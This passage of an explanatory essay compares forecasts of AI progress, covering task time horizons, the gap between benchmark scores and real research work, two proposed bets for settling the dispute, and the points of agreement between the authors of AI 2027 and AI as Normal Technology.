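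Time horizons also depend on the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs its models for users. METR's newer tests also suggest this. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It also quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

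### Where the two sides disagree

Cotra and Todd found that forecasts had been too low, but most of those forecasts were of test results. Naam was judging work inside companies, so his argument doesn't contradict their finding.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He uses "superintelligence perspective" for the view that AI will soon automate most AI research, quickly become far more capable than any human and transform the world shortly afterwards. He doubts the predicted speed and scale, but argues that the strongest sceptical arguments don't challenge the direction. He also thinks people who hold this view have the better forecasting record. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,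 and AI did so in July 2025.

Someone who had given that result a 50% chance would deserve about 22 times as much credit for it as the superforecasters, but only on a question about mathematics. Being right about the direction of progress is also a modest achievement, because it doesn't show whether superintelligence is imminent. Naam doesn't think it is, yet he agrees that AI's abilities are impressive. Williams's point matters more for policy, because a society that expects AI to eventually automate research has reason to prepare even if it doesn't know when that will happen.

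| Question | Type of disagreement | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How long are the tasks AI can complete today? | Level | Largely a matter of naming the tasks, the success rate and whose hours count |
| Do tests resemble a company's own work? | Task type | AI does worse on real work, but the size of the gap is uncertain |
| How fast is AI improving at real work? | Rate | At OpenAI, fast at 50% success and apparently slow at 80% |
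| Will AI soon automate AI research? | Extrapolation | Depends on whether reliability on real work catches up |

The rate of improvement is the most promising double crux. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's reliability on real work doubled every four months, as some recent estimates suggest for METR's tests, it would reach today's level on tests in under two years. If it doubled every 19 months, that would take about eight years. These estimates are rough, especially since Fithian found that some doublings are much harder than others, but they show why the factor of 33 can't settle the argument by itself.

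Two bets could test the parts of the dispute that evidence can reach:

1. *Rate.* OpenAI reports that in October 2027 its agents completed at least 70% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help. The bet is void if OpenAI publishes no such figure by the end of 2027, or has changed how it rates tasks or counts successes.

2. *Task type.* By the end of 2027, a team that both sides trust picks 200 tasks at random from those that researchers at a leading AI company recently finished. The team times skilled newcomers on each task, and the company's best model tries each task once without help. Reviewers who don't know which work came from AI decide whether it is good enough to use. Naam's side wins if the model's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks is at least six times as long as on these. If the 95% confidence interval for that ratio includes six, nobody wins.

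The 70% in the first bet falls between two plausible outcomes. Between March and October 2026, the odds that an agent would complete a task of this length rose about 3.6-fold. If the odds keep growing at that pace, the share will reach about 83% by October 2027. If they grow at half that pace, it will reach about 62%.

The terms of the second bet answer objections to Naam's comparison. Using only finished tasks excludes most impossible ones, timing newcomers makes the hours comparable with METR's, and selecting tasks at random prevents either side from choosing favourable examples. The threshold of six is roughly the geometric midpoint between no gap (a ratio of one) and a 33-fold gap.

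### What the opposing camps agree on

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are perhaps the best-known statements of opposite views about AI's future. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025, they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three *AI 2027* authors and Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together and written the first draft.

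The statement lists 11 points of agreement, many of them conditional on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They think AI may reach the top of most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved the problem of making AI share human values, and that developers should be more open about their safety measures.

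On benchmarks, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about what a high score means. They think AI could do superbly on a programming test and still be unable to replace software engineers. *AI 2027* also acknowledges a gap between tests and real work, but considers it smaller and treats some tests as important evidence that AI could soon automate AI research. A year later, Naam's critique also concerned the size of that gap.

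People who disagree can still make the same mistake. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". Six months after they published the statement, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Whether that counts depends on whether mathematics is a science and how much human help "independently" allows. So the prediction was either proved wrong years early or too vague to judge, even though people on both sides had edited it carefully.

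### When the answer lies years ahead

The joint statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop where some of its authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. They disagreed "wildly" about the long term, but their forecasts for the next few years largely overlapped. If two theories predict the same events until 2029, events before then can do little to show which is right. The authors said they were working on measurements that might distinguish their two futures earlier.

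Checking who has forecast well so far may not help much either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it is still an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from everyone else in their views on long-term risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), write that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, or to find a middle ground between theirs and that of *AI 2027*. Someone who expects gradual change may treat a surprising result as an exception, while someone who expects an explosion may see it as the start of one. Writing down expectations beforehand makes it harder to fit a result to one's worldview, but only if somebody thought to ask about that result.

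People may also bet on what is easy to measure rather than what they care about. When the writer Freddie deBoer proposed a wager about AI's effects on the economy, a commenter objected that regulation could hold those effects back even if the technology was revolutionary. Someone who was right about what AI can do could then lose a bet on economic output. People who disagree about AI's abilities therefore need a criterion that regulation can't affect, though the wager would still be a good test for people who disagree about the economy.
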